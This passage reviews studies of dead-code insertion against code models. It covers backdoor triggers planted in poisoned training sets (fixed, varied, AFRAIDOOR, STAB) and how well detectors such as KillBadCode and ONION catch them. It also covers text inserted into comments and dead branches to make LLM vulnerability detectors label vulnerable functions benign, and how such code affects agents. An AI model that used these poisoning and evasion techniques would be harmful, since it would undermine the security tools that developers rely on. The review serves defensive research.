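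Two papers compare fixed and varied dead code with triggers made separately for each program. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) introduced AFRAIDOOR, an attack that uses such per-program triggers. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added another, STAB, and tested all four kinds of trigger against KillBadCode.

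The table gives recall in per cent for training sets in which 5% of the programs were poisoned. In every case, the task was to predict the names of Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code. The spectral signatures method uses a trained model's internal vectors to look for poisoned programs.

| Detector | Experiment | Fixed | Varied | AFRAIDOOR | STAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
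| Spectral signatures | *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* | 92.85 | 91.20 | 27.63 | not tested |
| Spectral signatures | Chang and colleagues | 35.78 | 31.45 | 9.67 | 4.23 |
| ONION | Chang and colleagues | 42.34 | 37.89 | 13.78 | 6.45 |
| KillBadCode | Chang and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 25.40 | 21.25 |

In each row, the fixed trigger was at least as easy to find as the varied one, and the program-specific triggers were much harder to find. KillBadCode's recall on fixed and varied triggers was also 100% in most of Chang and colleagues' other tests, and never below 99.99%. Its recall on the two program-specific attacks ranged from about 18% to 29%.

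The ranking of the triggers by detection rate is more reliable than the rates themselves. Spectral signatures found 92.85% of the fixed triggers in one experiment and 35.78% in the other, even though both experiments used the same type of trigger, poisoning rate, task and source of programs. The two groups used different samples and may have configured the detector differently.

KillBadCode had perfect recall but also raised many false alarms. Chang and colleagues report F1 scores of 35% to 45% for its detection of fixed and varied triggers, which at 100% recall imply a precision of 21% to 29%. KillBadCode must therefore have flagged roughly 13% to 20% of the clean programs, far more than the 3% to 5% that Sun and colleagues report for Python code search.

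Human reviewers found the program-specific triggers hardest too. The three engineers who had found every fixed trigger and 88.89% of the varied ones found only 4.45% of AFRAIDOOR's. They also spent an average of 126 minutes looking, compared with 44 minutes for the fixed trigger and 67 for the varied one. About 97% of the programs they flagged in the AFRAIDOOR set were clean. (The paper calls this the false-positive rate, but its figures only make sense as a share of the flagged programs.)

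AFRAIDOOR and STAB rename existing variables and insert no code. The detection rates are therefore low both because the trigger changes from program to program and because there is no foreign statement to find. These rates don't show how well KillBadCode would detect dead code written separately for each program. The closest evidence is CodeDetector's recall, which fell from 100% to 40.8% on CodeGPT's insertions. This suggests that variation also makes inserted code harder to find, although the result comes from a different detector.

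### From training sets to single programs

The results for KillBadCode and CodeDetector, and all of Chang and colleagues' detection rates, are for poisoned training sets. The outlier filter instead works on single programs at prediction time. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* also tests ONION on single programs, using models that had already learned the trigger.

In that test, ONION ranked the tokens in each altered program by how suspicious they were. If the trigger had ten tokens, for example, the researchers counted how many of the ten most suspicious tokens belonged to it. On the summary task, with CodeGPT as the language model, the average share was 41.58% for the fixed trigger, 21.33% for the varied one and 13.22% for AFRAIDOOR. On the function-name task, the fixed trigger's share was only 15.75%. The shares for the varied trigger and AFRAIDOOR matched those on the summary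 task to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

Deleting the suspicious tokens worked better than one would expect from these shares. Removing the single most suspicious token almost always stopped the fixed trigger from producing the attacker's output. For the varied trigger, removing one token worked 3.33% of the time on summaries and 74.93% of the time on function names. Success rose above 95% after five deletions for summaries and two for function names. A defender can therefore disable a trigger without finding all of it. But these tests used only programs that contained a trigger, so they don't measure how often ONION would damage predictions for clean programs.

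KillBadCode adds up evidence across many programs, so it can't work in the same way on one. Sun and colleagues found that poisoned programs were less predictable on average, but that their perplexity scores overlapped with those of clean programs. No single threshold separated the two groups well, even for dead-code triggers with many tokens. The high detection rate comes from the trigger's repetition across programs. A poisoner needs that repetition to teach the model the trigger, but an evasion attacker may need to alter only one program.

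A defender could keep the list of tokens that KillBadCode finds in the training set and search incoming programs for them. This would help against a poisoner, who has to reuse the trigger to activate the backdoor, but not against an evasion attacker whose inserted code never appeared in the training data.

CodeDetector has a similar limitation. It looks for tokens that lower the model's performance across a whole test set, as a learned trigger does. Most of DAMP's declarations changed the prediction only for the program they were made for, so inserting the same name into other programs might have little effect on average. A name like `introsorter`, which worked on several unrelated methods, would be easier to find this way.

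A service that receives thousands of programs could also run KillBadCode on a batch of them, as if the batch were a training set. If an attacker had submitted the same template many times, its tokens might get a high total score. Sun and colleagues found every poisoned program in batches of training data as small as 1,000 programs, but 1% of those programs contained the same one-token trigger. If only one program in a batch of that size were altered, the inserted tokens' total would come from that program alone, and any unusual name in an unaltered program could score higher.

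## Inserted code and classifiers built on large language models

The classifiers and detectors described so far assess dead code by its words and structure, but a large language model can also reason about it. A current model will almost certainly answer no if asked whether the block behind `if (false)` in the `largest` method ever runs. Even then, the block may still affect the model's answer about whether the method is vulnerable.

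### Prompting, reasoning and running the code

CodeBERT needs fine-tuning on labelled examples before it can detect vulnerabilities, but a prompted large language model can answer from its general training when given the code and an instruction in plain English. That training probably included discussions of dead code and many of the standard templates, since most of the papers that Asgari and colleagues reviewed use dead-code insertion.

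Inserted dead code never runs, but its tokens are part of the model's input and affect the calculation that produces the answer. If the prompt asks only for a label, the model has little chance to work out which lines can run. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can use them to identify and disregard a dead block.

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, through software known as a harness or scaffold. It can search a project's files, compile the program and run it, which gives it evidence unaffected by dead code. It can also delete a suspicious block and check whether the tests still pass. But dead code can waste an agent's time or lead it to the wrong file.

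### The same kind of text in five places

*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* tests six language models on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. Each model labelled functions as vulnerable or benign. The researchers took the functions that a model had correctly labelled as vulnerable and added text chosen to make the model label them benign.

They put the text in five places: a new name for an existing variable, a comment, the name of an unused preprocessor macro (a shorthand for other code), a region that the preprocessor removes before the C code is compiled, and a dead branch behind `if (0)`. The text was the same in every function, so the dead branch was a fixed template.

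CodeAstra is a seven-billion-parameter model that its developer fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities. The other five are general or code models that the researchers only prompted. The table gives the percentage of correct detections that each model lost.

| Model | Dead branch | Comment | Unused macro | Discarded region | New variable name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 59.79 | 64.50 | 96.33 | 99.03 | 34.66 |
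| CodeAstra | 72.12 | 78.60 | 75.48 | 42.59 | 4.72 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.58 | 4.00 | 86.83 | 0.18 | 1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 63.15 | 91.53 | 85.81 | 98.84 | 26.94 |
| GPT-4o | 19.09 | 65.48 | 42.35 | 71.61 | 31.09 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.58 | 18.34 | 21.57 | 28.14 | 10.62 |

With the dead branch inserted, three of the models lost more than half of their correct detections, and the two OpenAI models lost almost a fifth. StarCoder2 lost very few, but its share of lost detections rose to 32.86% when the researchers chose the text specifically for that model. Choosing the text for CodeAstra raised its share to 97.51%.

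Many of these detections were unreliable even before the text was added. CodeAstra flagged 69.08% of the vulnerable functions, but it also flagged 70.0% of a separate set of 500 benign ones, so it was no better than guessing. GPT-5-mini flagged 73.62% of the vulnerable functions and 54.4% of the benign ones. The added text easily changed labels, but a changed label doesn't always mean that the model had recognised the vulnerability in the original code.

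### Recognising `if (0)` and ignoring it

The researchers interpret the dead-branch results as a sign that current detectors have a limited ability to resolve dead code. This may be true, but the results for comments suggest another explanation. All of these models can presumably identify a comment as text that never runs. With a comment added, however, GPT-4o lost 65.48% of its detections, more than three times as many as with the dead branch. Text can evidently change a model's label even when the model can recognise that the text has no effect on the program. A direct test would be to ask each model whether the inserted branch can run and compare its answer with the label it gives the function.

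The comparison between dead branches and comments is also slightly uneven, because the text in a dead branch could contain only letters, digits and underscores, while a comment could contain almost any printable character. This may partly explain why comments did more damage to most of the models.

The figures also don't measure the effect of a plain `if (0)` block. Random variable names flipped between 7% and 30% of detections, depending on the model. But the researchers inserted random text only in comments, where it flipped 13.2% of detections, compared with 91.5% for the chosen text. If dead branches behave similarly, most of their effect comes from the words inside, and a block left over from debugging would do far less harm.

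GPT-5-mini is the only reasoning model of the six. It resisted misleading comments much better than GPT-4o, but did only slightly better on dead branches. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. All six models were released by August 2025, and newer models may do better.

Deleting comments and preprocessor lines before classification completely stopped three of the five attacks but did not remove the dead branch. Retraining Llama3.1-8B on all five attacks only reduced the dead-branch attack's success rate from 86.66% to 68.20%. A parser could also easily remove a block guarded by a literal `0`, but an attacker could then switch to a less obvious condition.

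Dead code that was not chosen to mislead the model can instead make it more likely to call a function vulnerable. *LLMxCPG* (2025) presents a detector that uses a graph of the program's syntax and flow to select the code that a language model reads. On PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions, a set of harmless changes that included unexecuted code lowered the detector's precision but raised its recall.

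### Agents that look for vulnerabilities

Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, give agents a harder task than choosing a label. The agent receives a whole codebase and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. Zhu and colleagues alter the code to protect it from hostile agents, rather than to attack a classifier.

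The study compares two kinds of change. The first, labelled synthetic, is a set of six standard transformations from earlier robustness tests. The second comes from about 2,000 real C and C++ commits, which are sets of edits saved by developers. A language model found recurring changes in these commits, such as moving repeated code into a shared function and checking return values. Another agent then applied the 21 most common changes to the test projects.

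The table gives success rates in per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex harness, the most successful of the six agents on unaltered code.

| Version of the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3 |
| Reformatted | 66.7 |
| `if`-`else` turned into `switch` | 65.0 |
| Comments removed | 58.3 |
| Dead code inserted | 53.3 |
| Average of the six synthetic changes | 49.7 |
| Average of the 21 mined changes | 36.8 |
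| Loops turned into recursion | 31.6 |
| Identifiers renamed | 23.3 |

Dead code lowered the success rate by ten percentage points, somewhat less than the average synthetic change did. This figure is uncertain. The rates for the individual changes are all consistent with 60 runs each (20 tasks attempted three times), which would make the difference six runs. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of repeats for other versions of the code, some success rates moved by up to six points. They tested inserted dead code with only this one agent.

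### Familiar templates or larger changes?

Zhu and colleagues argue that agents can recognise and undo synthetic changes, whereas mined changes look like normal development. The table only partly supports this, because two of the synthetic changes, renaming and recursion, lowered the success rate more than the average mined change did. The average success rate is higher for synthetic changes because the other four had little effect or, in two cases, raised the rate slightly.

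A second experiment tested whether an agent could reverse the changes. The agent first rewrote the altered code to make the vulnerability easier to find, then searched for it. When told which change had been made, it recovered 25.9 points of success on synthetic changes but only 3.5 on mined ones. Dead code had lowered success by only ten points in total, so the first figure is weak evidence about dead code and must come mainly from the two most damaging synthetic changes. An agent can undo one of those by giving the variables sensible names again.

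The mined changes may also have been larger. Their median number of changed lines ranged from 154 to 7,215, depending on the type of change. Zhu and colleagues give no sizes for the synthetic changes, so their comparison doesn't control for size. Among the mined changes, size didn't reliably predict the effect. Replacing raw memory pointers with objects that free the memory automatically changed a median of 368 lines and reduced the agent's success to about 25%. Renaming identifiers while keeping the old names as aliases changed a median of 7,215 lines and reduced it to about 36%. Size can't be the only factor, but it could explain part of the gap between mined and synthetic changes.

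As controls, Zhu and colleagues gave the agent the same budget for every version, and they ran each project's tests and replayed the known crash to confirm that the vulnerability was still there. They also restored the files' modification times so that an agent couldn't use them to find the edits. Giving the agent four times the budget didn't close the gap. In that test, which used six mined changes, the two most damaging from each of three groups, success on the altered code levelled off at about 41.7%.

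Removing dead code, one of the mined changes, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success to about 43%, a larger drop than inserting dead code caused. It also lowered the success of the other five agents. The deleted code may have contained useful clues. But Zhu and colleagues also reversed four of the other mined changes, for example by copying shared functions back into the places that call them, and every reversal lowered success on the four tasks they tried.

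How they chose the tasks may help explain why changes in both directions did harm. They kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved with Codex on the original code. Some of the original versions probably happened to suit the agent, and almost any substantial edit could remove that advantage. A small insertion would leave more of the original in place and so remove less of the advantage, which is another way size could matter.

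### Smaller effects on other tasks

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) found that agents coped well with most kinds of dead code. They tested nine language models, in 13 configurations, on 16 Python security puzzles in which the solver must recover a hidden text. Each agent could run shell commands and Python scripts. The table gives the average success rate over 1,040 attempts per version.

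| Version of the puzzle | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0 |
| Misleading comments | 97.0 |
| Never-true conditionals or redundant error handlers | 95.1 |
| Unused functions | 94.3 |
| Loops that never run | 88.5 |
| All four combined | 64.0 |

The guards were often complicated expressions whose value was hard to see, so the small losses are impressive. The combined version was much harder, even though Honarvar and colleagues limited the number of insertions to keep it about as long as the others. Mixing several kinds of insertion may stop an agent from dismissing them all with one rule.

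Agents made 8,776 tool calls on the combined version, up from 4,440. For example, they searched for words related to encryption, then read the lines around each match. Across the whole experiment, which also included much heavier obfuscation, 97.9% of failures occurred because the agent ran out of its 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1% because it gave a wrong answer. Here the inserted code mostly made more work for the agents, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' study 80% of the failures they examined were inputs that didn't trigger the vulnerability.

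The choice of puzzles favoured the agent, because Honarvar and colleagues picked ones that earlier models could already solve. In three of them, the agent only had to run the supplied program, which dead code can't interfere with.

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) altered whole Python projects and asked agents to fix reported bugs. They tested four models with two harnesses on two benchmarks, giving 16 configurations. The share of bugs fixed fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in six configurations. The cost of successful repairs rose by up to 22.9%.

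These figures understate what dead code alone might do. Each altered project received three changes drawn at random from a list of 14, only three of which insert dead code: an `if False` block, a string that is never read and a method whose body never runs. No more than about 55% of the altered projects can have contained any of these three.

The unread strings and dead methods were decoys containing words or names from the bug report. An agent that searched the project for those words would find the decoys along with the real code. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the report, and several decoy strings misled it. A string's appearance in the search results mattered more than whether the model could tell it was unused.

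Agents also noticed some of the insertions. In early trials, they often restored the original project when there were too many decoys, so Mahmud and colleagues limited each decoy to ten files. These agents noticed the repetition while working on a single project, whereas a poisoned classifier learns a repeated template during training. One agent instead found the altered code in the project's latest commit and reverted it. Detection was inconsistent, and another agent read altered code several times without remarking on it.

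### Comparing classifiers, prompted models and agents

The next table shows results for small classifiers, language models and agents. The last column gives the percentage of earlier successes that the system lost. For the agents, this is the net fall in the success rate.

| System | Task | Inserted code | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Predicting method names | Unused declaration, random name | 45.1 |
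| CodeAstra, fine-tuned | Detecting vulnerabilities | Dead branch, chosen text | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Detecting vulnerabilities | Dead branch, chosen text | 19.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | Detecting vulnerabilities | Dead branch, chosen text | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, agent | Triggering vulnerabilities | Standard dead code | 15.8 |
| 13 agent configurations | Security puzzles | Loops that never run | 9.7 |
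| 13 agent configurations | Security puzzles | Unused functions | 3.8 |

The agents' performance fell the least, but the code inserted for them was random, not chosen to mislead them. code2vec is a fairer comparison because the names added to its inputs were also random, and its performance fell far more. However, code2vec had to name methods, which is very different from solving puzzles as the agents did. An agent can also check its answer by running code and try again if it is wrong.

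A cleaner experiment would give one model the same altered programs with and without tools. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It compares 15 language models and two coding agents on programs altered with 19 kinds of obfuscation, including guards whose value is hard to work out. The agents found more vulnerabilities than the models did on their own, but obfuscation still affected them. Some changes improved detection, apparently by removing misleading clues. Models with fewer than eight billion parameters were the least stable, and increasing size beyond that brought diminishing returns.

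The same study reports that reasoning models did better on unaltered code but were more sensitive to obfuscation. Honarvar and colleagues found that high reasoning settings made little difference. These findings could both hold if reasoning mainly helps on unaltered code, where the puzzles left almost no room for improvement. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from none to high increased its success on the original code from 20.0% to 63.3%, but its success never exceeded 33.2% at any setting on code with the six mined changes from the budget test. Reasoning widened the gap between original and altered code without lowering the agent's success on either.

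Most of the dead code in these agent experiments either sits behind a condition that is always false or computes a value that nothing reads, and an agent can check for both. The unguarded lines that a language model writes in the attack by Duan and colleagues would be a harder test.
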